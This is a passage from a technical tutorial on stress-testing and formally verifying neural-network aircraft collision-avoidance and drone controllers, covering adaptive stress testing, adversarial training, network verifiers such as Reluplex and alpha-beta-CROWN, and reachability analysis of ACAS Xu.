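The search found various failures in encounters involving two or three aircraft. In one encounter that Koren and colleagues reproduce, two aircraft had to cross paths, and the pilots' responses to the ACAS X advisories led to an NMAC. Lee and colleagues passed their findings to the development team. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS in parallel simulations and searched for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Such cases show where a replacement is worse than the system already in service, even if it is safer overall.

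Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper bound on the probability of any other single path. The total probability of failure can be higher, since a thousand different paths, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to one in a thousand. The bound also assumes that the search found the most likely path, and they warn that it may find only a local optimum. All of these probabilities depend on how accurate the models of wind, sensors and pilots are.

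### The tester's reward also needs checking

Adaptive stress testing trains a learner to find a controller's faults by maximizing a reward, so a reviewer should examine that reward as carefully as the one used to train the controller. In the wind example, reducing the penalty α from 20 to 5 raises the calm flight's score to −6.05, the best of the three. The learner would then stop looking for failures, and a report that it found none would provide no information about the controller. The ACAS X tests used an infinite penalty.

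The signs in the reward formula also matter. Koren and colleagues write the likelihood term as −*g*(*a*) and recommend a *g* proportional to log *P*(*a*), which taken literally would reward unlikely disturbances. In an example with a car and a pedestrian, they set α to −100,000, which in their formula would give the learner 100,000 points for never finding a collision. The accompanying text makes the intended direction clear, so these are probably notation errors, but the same errors in code could ruin a test.

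Other rewards favour minor failures over serious ones. Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024), in *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, trained a tester against ArduCopter, a widely used drone autopilot written as conventional software. The tester is rewarded partly for the number of requirements each of its actions violates. Unless the requirements are weighted, two minor deviations score more than one crash.

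Kuutti and colleagues reward the lead car at every step with the inverse of the gap in seconds, up to 100 points. This formula rewards tailgating as well as collisions. Keeping the follower 0.2 seconds behind without a collision would give 5 points per step, or about 500 in total at their discount factor of 0.99, while the collision step itself gives at most 100. The lead car still learned to cause collisions, probably because the follower kept trying to restore its two-second gap.

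### Importance-driven testing

A search can also go through every state of a simplified model, starting with those where the controller's decision matters most. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. The model must have finitely many states and known transition probabilities.

For each state, the program calculates two probabilities of staying safe. The optimistic one assumes that the policy makes the best possible choice wherever nobody has tested it yet, and the pessimistic one assumes the worst. The importance of a state is the largest difference that a single choice there can make to the optimistic probability:

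$$\text{rank}(s)=\max_{a,a'}\bigl(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)-e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\bigr)$$

If the best turn leaves a 99% chance of safety and the worst leaves 98%, the rank is 0.01. If the worst leaves 40%, the rank is 0.59, and the program tests that state first. It queries the policy for its action there, deletes the other options from the model, and recalculates the optimistic and pessimistic probabilities of safety. The program verifies a state as safe once its pessimistic probability meets the requirement, and as unsafe once its optimistic probability fails to meet it.

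On a grid with 196 states, Pranger and colleagues needed only 33 queries to classify every state for a learned policy. The policy was unsafe in 51 states. Their drone task has 25,517 states, and the drone must reach a goal in random wind without hitting a building or leaving the permitted area. Other researchers had computed the drone's policies from a model, rather than learning them, and had designed them to be safe.

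| Wind noise setting | States where the policy was unsafe although safety was possible |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 775 |

"Safe" here means at least a 95% chance of avoiding a violation, so up to 5% of flights from a verified state may still have one. An operator would want a much stricter threshold.

At a noise setting of 0.75, random testing with a budget of 50,000 queries produced an average of 613 failed tests, but only 15 states were avoidably unsafe. Most of the failed tests must therefore have been repeats, starts from unavoidably unsafe states, or chance failures from states that meet the 95% threshold, and random testing can't tell these apart.

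Requiring a complete list of states seriously limits this method, because a real aircraft's position, speed and tilt vary continuously. For a skiing video game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it can miss failures in the untested states, so the result is no longer a proof.

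### Training against an adversary

Once a search can find difficult conditions, a developer can use it during training. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a policy μ and an adversary ν play against each other, and every point the policy gains is a point the adversary loses:

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\right]$$

The two take turns, one learning while the other stays fixed.

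Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. Their simulated aircraft weighs 4.9 kg and follows roughly figure-eight paths. The adversary alters six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, within limits on size and rate of change taken from flight data. It does not control the turbulence or the wind of 3 to 7 m/s, which vary at random.

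The comparison policies trained with random changes to the coefficients under the same limits. Each method produced four policies per training length, and each policy flew 1,000 test flights against a new adversary that had trained against a conventional controller.

| Training | Iterations | Average path error | Average of each flight's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
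| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

With enough training, the adversary helped most with large errors. Other policies occasionally strayed by up to 25 m, while the best adversarially trained ones rarely exceeded 15 m. With too little training, the adversary produced worse policies than random changes did. The test adversary created new sequences of disturbances, but it altered the same six coefficients within the same limits. The experiment therefore shows that the benefit carried over to new disturbances of the same kind, but not whether it would extend to other kinds, such as a faulty airspeed sensor.

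Experiments with corrupted position signals are less encouraging. An adversarial observation is a false input, often only slightly wrong, chosen to mislead the policy while the aircraft flies normally. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained four drone policies against adversaries that contributed 10% to 40% of each command. They measured how much false observations distorted each policy's estimates of its future reward. The policy trained with a 30% adversary was least affected at most attack strengths, but at one strength the 20% policy was less affected than it.

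The researchers therefore built a program that switches between the policies in flight. It produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than a standard adversarially trained policy. The test had 100 flights, so the difference is at most about five flights and could be due to chance. Two standard robust policies earned notably low rewards against a kind of position error that had not appeared in training, because they overcompensated.

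In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) started from a policy trained against interference with its commands and exposed it to false observations that grew stronger in stages. At each stage, they kept the spread of its prediction errors close to that of the stage before. They then tested the policy with a constant error in the satellite position, which the training had not included. The policy reached its destination within 500 steps in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust policies. Several of those other policies did worse than an ordinary policy with no adversarial training, so training against one disturbance can make a policy worse at handling another.

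A flight counts as a success in this test if it arrives in time, even if it passes too close to an obstacle. In another test, the false position made obstacles seem farther away than they were. Most policies still arrived, and the gradually trained one needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. Panda and colleagues did not train the final policy on the attack, but they did use it, in the form of a small position error, to help choose that policy from three training stages.

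Their reward figures are hard to interpret because the collision term, as printed, subtracts the drone's distance from the obstacle's centre divided by the obstacle's radius. The drone therefore loses one point at the obstacle's edge and none at its centre.

### Judging a failure and retraining on it

A failure found by a search may not be physically plausible, so it needs checking before anyone redesigns the controller. The adversary that Marquis and colleagues used can move six coefficients separately, and in the flight they show, it mostly held them at their limits. Real causes such as ice or damage would probably change several coefficients together. An engineer should ask what physical event could produce the disturbance, and repeat the flight in a more detailed simulator if one exists.

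The failure should also be avoidable. Kuutti and colleagues criticise an earlier driving test in which the adversary rammed the other car from behind at high speed, which would have been the adversary's fault on a real road. In a finite model, the optimistic probability of Pranger and colleagues can be used to determine whether a failure was avoidable. In other cases, the tester can replay the same disturbances with a different controller. If that controller doesn't crash, the failure was avoidable, but a second crash doesn't prove that it was unavoidable.

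Finally, the failure must occur within the stated operating conditions. A crash in 20 m/s wind doesn't violate a claim that covers winds only up to 10 m/s, although a crash at 10.5 m/s suggests the claim has little margin. The same three checks apply to counterexamples from an attempted proof.

Adding a valid failure to the training flights may teach the policy to handle only that case. Marquis and Farhood trained their fixed-wing policies with a rudder or aileron stuck at one of five positions. The standard network's largest error was 37 m when the rudder was stuck at these positions or others between them, and 160 m when the rudder fluttered. The average of each flight's largest error rose from 12 m to 79 m. They conclude that the network had overfitted to stationary faults. The better designs, which adjusted their internal settings to the fault, handled the flutter, so the design of the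 network mattered as well as the choice of training flights.

A single search may also find too few kinds of failure. Kuutti and colleagues found that each training run of their lead car tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, which varied between runs. In one run, the lead car alternated between high and low speed until the follower came close while accelerating hard. In another, it slowed down, sped up again and then braked as the follower caught up. A developer who retrains a policy should therefore run several new searches against it, exclude some kinds of failure from the training, and measure the failure rate again under normal conditions.

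### When the search finds nothing

Kuutti and colleagues gave their tester 2,500 episodes per run to cause a collision. When it tested the reinforcement-trained network with the lead car limited to 17 to 35 m/s, the runs that produced a collision took an average of 2,451 episodes to reach the first one. If each run had stopped at 2,000 episodes, the study would probably have reported no collisions in that speed range.

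The bound of about 3/*N* on the failure rate after *N* clean flights doesn't apply to a directed search, because the bound assumes independent flights drawn from the operating conditions. A directed search chooses each flight based on earlier ones and may keep returning to the same harmless region. A long search that finds nothing is more reassuring if the same program, with the same budget, has found faults that engineers planted in a similar controller, but it still doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate.

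For the drone policies at the three lower noise settings, however, Pranger and colleagues accounted for all 25,517 states, so finding no avoidable failure proves that none exists, within the model and at the 95% threshold.

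## Proving what the network outputs

A neural network verifier calculates with ranges of inputs instead of single ones, so it can work without the finite list of states that the method of Pranger and colleagues needs.

Marzari and colleagues define the task by a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of forbidden outputs. The network violates the property if

$$\exists\, x\in X:\ f(x)\in Y$$

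A counterexample is an input in *X* that leads to an output in the forbidden set *Y*. If none exists, the property holds for all of *X*. The set *X* is usually a box, with a lower and upper limit for each input variable. For a policy that drives the motors, *X* might contain the states in which the drone is already rolling fast to the right, and *Y* the commands that would roll it further.

### A network small enough to check by hand

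Most networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU units. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). *Reluplex* uses a tiny network with one input and two such units as its running example:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1 and *y* must stay below 1.2. The simplest method is to pass the whole interval through the network. Each unit then outputs something between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that *y* stays below 1.2. It is too high because the two units never output 1 together. The first does so only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is −1.

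Splitting the input box at zero removes the problem:

| Input *x* | First unit | Second unit | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Every input lies in one of the two halves, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds. With a cut at 0.5 instead, the upper bound on *y* in the left-hand piece would be 1.5, so that piece would need another cut. If the limit were 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove the property, but testing *x* = 1 would disprove it.

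### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Intervals ignore the fact that both units depend on the same input. Linear relaxation keeps part of that connection by enclosing each unit between straight lines. If a unit's input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then

$$\text{ReLU}(z)\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, the first unit is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When these bounds are added, *x* cancels, so the sum is at most 1 and the verifier needs no split. For the lower bound, any line α*z* with slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, so the program can search for the slopes that give the tightest result.

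In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up from layer to layer, and the final bound is often too loose. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases. It bounds each case, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. A split can divide the input box, or it can fix one ReLU as active (its input is positive) or inactive (its output is zero). The search ends when no cases remain or when it finds a counterexample.

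The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and uses a graphics processor to work on many cases at once. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β stands for a technique that tightens the bounds using the decisions made at each split.

### Constraint solving

Reluplex searches for a counterexample and concludes that the property holds if it can rule out every possibility. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and the algorithm temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

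For example, Reluplex can check whether the small network can output at least 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero, then raises *y* to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That output no longer matches the unit's input, so Reluplex raises the input and *x* to 0.5 as well. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output stays at zero. All the constraints now hold, so *x* = 0.5 is a solution.

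If Reluplex repairs the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. In the *Reluplex* experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex solved eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within the limit of four hours per problem. Its successor, Marabou, also handles convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

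### Soundness, completeness and the cost of an answer

A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, claim that it is sound and complete for ReLU networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the first row of the table above illustrates.

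For a safety review, soundness matters more. An undecided property tells the reviewer that work remains, whereas a false proof can hide a crash.

Complete verification can be slow because each undecided ReLU can be active or inactive. *n* such units give up to $2^n$ combinations, each a separate linear problem. For 300 units that is about $2\times10^{90}$. Good bounds eliminate most combinations in practice, but *Reluplex* proves that the problem is NP-complete. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks, using a ReLU to check that at least one of three statements is true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do. The worst-case time of known complete verifiers grows exponentially with the number of units.

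A larger box of inputs can also take much longer to check. Reluplex tried to prove that the network's advisory stays the same throughout a box around one input point. This took 6 seconds for the smallest box and four hours for a box ten times as wide in every direction.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The standard test uses the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 instances. Property 3 is the requirement to turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching:

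| Input | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (within 3.4° of straight ahead) |
| Intruder's relative heading | 3.10 radians or more, up to π (head-on, within 2.4°) |
| Own speed | at least 980 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 ft/s |

Throughout this box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. These networks recommend the option with the lowest score, so the network has to recommend one of the four turns.

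Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 current tools did on this test, with 116 seconds allowed per instance. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. (Result tables usually print "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a violation, because the solver is looking for a counterexample.) The table below compares PyRAT's times with the original ones, with instances matched to properties by their order in the results.

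| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 for a distant, much slower intruder | 41 networks proved, 2.7 hours each on average; 4 unfinished | 45 proved, 1 to 3 seconds each |
| 3: turn for an oncoming intruder ahead | 42 networks proved, 11 minutes each on average | the same 42 proved, about 1 to 3 seconds each |
| 6: "clear of conflict" for an intruder far enough away | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10 seconds |
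| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | unfinished | violated; counterexample found in 2 seconds |

Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement. The network was already violating Property 7 while the proof was unfinished, so an unfinished proof should not be taken as a sign that a property holds.

Most of the 47 violations concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. The Reluplex team had already found many of these and judged them acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Checking property 8 revealed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce, and the team planned to retrain the network.

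### Larger networks

Across the competition's main benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances. Its results for individual benchmarks show that size alone doesn't determine difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
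| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

In some of the VGG-16 instances, only one pixel can vary, which probably leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state. The benchmark designers also removed many easy instances from the two middle rows, so the success rates in those rows would be higher on a random selection.

Flight policies vary just as widely. The MonoRace policy has fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network. A box for SkyDreamer would have to cover both its memory and every pixel of its input.

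One competition benchmark joins a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier therefore needs bounds on only these four inputs instead of on every pixel. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. In each instance, the task was to determine whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula. A proof on this benchmark covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

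When exact methods are too slow, probabilistic methods can bound the probability or proportion of bad inputs. Marzari and colleagues describe early methods, such as PROVEN and randomized smoothing, which rely on restrictive assumptions about the noise or deal mainly with classification. A newer method, PT-LiRPA, adds probabilistic reasoning to linear relaxation and needs no specific noise model.

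These methods do not guarantee the result for every input. Even if at most 0.1% of a box leads to a forbidden command, a hovering drone might stay in that part for a long time. Some competition tools switch to such methods for large networks, so a reviewer should ask which kind of guarantee a "verified" result provides.

### How a proof can mislead

A proof may cover the wrong inputs. Two aircraft in the box for property 3 approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft only about 20 ft sideways in that time, far less than the 500 ft in the definition of a near mid-air collision. The property is a reasonable check on the network's output, but the proof gives almost no evidence that the aircraft can avoid the intruder.

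The networks measure heading from −π to π, and both ends mean exactly head-on. The box requires a heading of 3.10 or more, so it includes intruders slightly to one side of head-on but excludes those equally far to the other side, at around −3.12. By volume, the box makes up about one part in 40 million of the input range that property 7 covers.

Properties 1 and 2, which account for 90 of the 186 instances, cover the same unusual range of inputs. The aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 ft/s, faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder's is at most 60 ft/s, or 36 knots. An operator of slower drones would learn nothing about normal flights from these proofs.

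Boxes can also include situations where the property shouldn't apply. The competition runs properties 3 and 4 on three networks that the Reluplex team had excluded, and all three violate both. These networks are used when there has been no earlier alert and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more, so an intruder that passes within a second is no threat and "clear of conflict" is a sensible answer.

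Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but both the verifier and the aircraft's computer round their results. *Reluplex* used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and restored its equations when the accumulated error passed one millionth. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee soundness. It reported that property 2 fails on 35 of 36 networks, but judging by the order of the competition's results, the property fails on only 34. Rounding may have produced a false counterexample in 2017, or the two studies may have encoded the property slightly differently.

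The competition organisers now run each counterexample through a fixed version of the network software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the outcome in such borderline cases may still depend on the details of the computation. A developer can reduce the problem by proving a stronger property, for example that the best turn beats "clear of conflict" by a margin much larger than any rounding error.

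Verifiers also have bugs. In the main benchmarks, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers, nnenum for 58 and α,β-CROWN for one. These counts combine wrong answers with violations reported without a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a reported proof can't be checked this way. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, although it had given ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

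Running two independently written verifiers makes an undetected bug less likely. A better safeguard is a verifier that writes out its proof for a small separate program to check, and the organisers want to require this eventually.

The last limit is that each proof covers a single output at a single moment, even with a sensible box and a flawless verifier. A network would satisfy property 3 if it recommended a left turn one second and a right turn the next. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how the whole sequence of advisories moves them, and Bak and Tran found collisions with ACAS Xu networks despite proofs of this kind.

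## Proving the controller and aircraft safe together

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 400 m, and a verifier has proved that its policy commands a full climb at every altitude below 420 m. The aircraft sinks through 420 m at 10 m/s. A full climb command reduces the rate of descent by 2 m/s every second, so the aircraft loses another 25 m before it stops sinking. It violates the requirement by reaching 395 m, even though the policy commanded a full climb at every altitude below 420 m, as proved.

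Small errors can also build up. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy robust at every step can still violate a safety requirement over a long flight. A closed-loop proof therefore has to cover the network and the equations of motion together.

### Moving a set of states forward

Forward reachability analysis does for a whole set of states what a simulator does for one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the motion as

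$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\delta\,\bigl(F(x_t)+B\,u(x_t)+\epsilon_t\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u(x_t)$ is the network's command, *B* describes how the command acts on the aircraft, *F* contains the rest of the flight equations, $\epsilon_t$ is a disturbance within stated limits, and δ is the time step. The program begins with a set $\hat X_0$ that contains every permitted starting state. It bounds the network's commands over that set, as network verifiers do, and computes a set $\hat X_1$ that contains every state that can follow. It then repeats the process from $\hat X_1$. If $A_t$ is the set of unsafe states at step *t*, the aircraft is safe for *T* steps when

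$$\hat X_t\cap A_t=\emptyset\quad\text{for every } t=0,\dots,T$$

The true reachable sets usually have shapes too complicated to compute, so the program uses larger, simpler sets that contain them. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may be unable to reach them.

A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the sets can grow. An aircraft should fly at 430 m, and once a second its policy commands a climb rate of (430 − *h*)/2 m/s, where *h* is its altitude in metres. Gusts can shift its altitude by up to 1 m each second. It starts between 420 and 440 m, where commands range from −5 to +5 m/s.

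The simplest program adds the ranges. The lowest possible altitude after one second is 420 − 5 − 1 = 414 m, and the highest is 446 m. The commands over that wider range lie between −8 and +8 m/s, so the next set runs from 405 to 455 m. In the third second, the commands reach ±12.5 m/s and the set runs from 391.5 to 468.5 m. This extends below the 400 m floor, so the proof fails.

| Time | True range | Altitude and command bounded separately | With linear bounds on the command |
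|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 420–440 m | 420–440 m | 420–440 m |
| 1 s | 424–436 m | 414–446 m | 423.8–436.2 m |
| 2 s | 426–434 m | 405–455 m | 425.7–434.3 m |
| 3 s | 427–433 m | 391.5–468.5 m | 426.6–433.4 m |

In reality the aircraft gets closer to 430 m every second. The program went wrong by combining the lowest altitude with the descent commanded at the highest, although the policy climbs at 5 m/s when the aircraft is at 420 m. Linear bounds preserve the connection between altitude and command. The last column shows the range computed by assuming that a verifier has proved only that the command is within 0.2 m/s of (430 − *h*)/2, which is enough to keep the range close to the true one.

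Splitting the starting set also tightens the bounds. In the upper half, between 430 and 440 m, the commands lie between −5 and 0 m/s, so an aircraft that starts there is between 424 and 441 m after one second. An aircraft that starts in the lower half is between 419 and 436 m. The combined range is 419 to 441 m, compared with 414 to 446 m without the split. But in a model with 12 state variables, cutting each variable's range once produces 4,096 pieces.

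Boxes also lose precision when a set rotates. If the flight equations turn a square set by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the next step begins from that larger box. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, avoids much of this growth by using zonotopes, which are shapes built from line segments and can tilt with the set. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA did better in tests with vehicles that change heading because their own tool, CLIPPER, outputs upright boxes.

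A program can also bound each later state with a formula in terms of the starting state, which preserves relationships between variables over many steps. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes this method as slower but more precise. CLIPPER uses it only at steps where the faster method fails. CLIPPER can also split the set of possible states partway through a flight. In two tests with 96 pieces each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

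### Working backward from a collision

The analysis can also work backward from the unsafe states to the earlier states that lead to them. In the altitude example, an aircraft that will be below 400 m in one second must be below 372 m now. At 372 m the policy climbs at 29 m/s, which would bring the aircraft to 401 m, and the worst gust lowers that to 400 m. The example puts no limit on the climb rate. An aircraft below 372 m is already under the 400 m floor, so a flight that starts above the floor can never drop below it, however long the flight lasts.

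A neural network is harder to trace backward than this formula because many different inputs can produce the same command. Bak and Tran solved this problem for the 45 ACAS Xu networks by listing candidate earlier states and running the networks on each one.

They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) follows each advisory immediately and exactly, the intruder flies straight, and both aircraft keep a constant speed. A proof of safety under these conditions would be weak evidence that the system is safe with noisy sensors or slow pilots. A collision under the same conditions is stronger evidence of a flaw, because only the system's advice can be at fault.

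Bak and Tran count a collision when the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. Only relative positions and headings matter, so they place the intruder at the origin, flying east. They then divide all possible collision states into small pieces. For each piece, their program uses the advisory the ownship was following to compute where both aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact for straight flight and steady turns. The program then runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued that advisory.

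The program repeats this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the piece is safe. If the program gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

Bak and Tran round each state to a grid before the network receives it, which keeps the number of network runs finite. The method therefore works for networks of any size or type. They prove that if the program keeps refining the grid, it will eventually either prove the rounded system safe or find a collision in the original one. A proof for the rounded system does not apply to the original networks, but a developer could install the rounding step in the aircraft so that the proof applies to the system it flies with.

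### Collisions in under a minute

The first attempt covered the full operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. Four squares of 500 ft covered the collision zone. With 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 vertical situations (same altitude or converging altitudes), that makes

$$4\times 11\times 12\times 240\times 5\times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

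pieces. The program usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these paths with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. Further searches in narrower speed ranges found more cases.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
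| 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | The system turned the ownship back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | The system kept advising a right turn in the last seconds; the aircraft came within 498.5 ft |
| 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | The advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn late in the encounter |

In the second case, the intruder approached from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path. Judging by their starting positions and speeds, the two would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if neither had turned. When they were 54,500 ft apart, the system advised a weak right turn, and it kept the ownship turning right for almost a minute. The aircraft ended up 254 ft apart.

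The fourth case has the most ordinary speeds, which could plausibly be those of a drone and an airliner descending towards an airport. The switch from left to right came as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the angle given to the network jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. The fault is in how the designers represented the angle, and a test of single decisions on one side of the jump would miss it.

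Many of the failures combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed limited to 1,000–1,200 ft/s. Using a finer grid, the program checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and proved the rounded system safe. The proof failed when they lowered the range to 950–1,000 ft/s, and they refined the grid until they found the collision at 964.1 ft/s in the original system.

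This proof is of little direct use to drone operators, since 1,000 ft/s is 592 knots, much faster than most drones fly. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 ft/s, an intruder can cross the 1,000 ft wide collision zone in half a second, so it can enter and leave between checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

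They also compared their method with an earlier forward analysis of a simpler system, HorizontalCAS. That analysis fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s and took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, the backward method proved the larger, rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds, which is at most about two processor-hours on their server. The forward method's advantage is that it can include sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay.

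### Comparison with random simulation

Bak and Tran then tested how many of these collisions ordinary simulation would find. They drew speeds and angles evenly from the full operating range and ran 100 batches of encounters at the same altitude and 100 batches with converging altitudes. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks.

| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
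|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward analysis | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A single batch of same-altitude encounters would almost certainly reveal that the system can fail. When the altitudes converge, a batch has about a 93% chance of containing no collision. Random sampling is less likely to find these collisions because the aircraft must come together horizontally just as they lose vertical separation.

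In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, but backward analysis found one with an intruder at 390 ft/s. A tester with only the simulation results might have wrongly concluded that the system was safe whenever the intruder was slow.

Neither method shows how often such collisions would happen in real traffic, which takes an encounter model.

### Why a low collision rate can hide collisions the system causes

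Designers usually judge an avoidance system by its risk ratio, which compares near mid-air collisions with and without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of encounters produces 1,000 near-collisions without any system and 125 with either of two candidate systems:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions prevented | 875 | 900 |
| Near-collisions not prevented | 125 | 100 |
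| New near-collisions caused | 0 | 25 |
| Total with the system | 125 | 125 |
| Risk ratio | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The ratio is the same, but System 2 steers 25 pairs of aircraft into danger they would otherwise have avoided. Bak and Tran's second case is a collision of this kind. A tester can count such cases by simulating every encounter with and without the system and listing those that are safe only without it.

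A regulator may still prefer a system that causes a few collisions and prevents many more, but the ratio depends on the traffic. If the system causes collisions mainly when a slow drone meets a fast aircraft, it could reduce collisions on average across all traffic and still make a particular drone operation more dangerous.

### An early prototype, and later work on it

Bak and Tran analysed networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so their results do not show that the current system is unsafe. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS Xu now issues vertical as well as horizontal advisories, and ACAS X accounts for sensor uncertainty by using a set of weighted possible states. Bak and Tran also tested the networks but not the table that the networks compress, so the collisions could come from the compression, the table or both.

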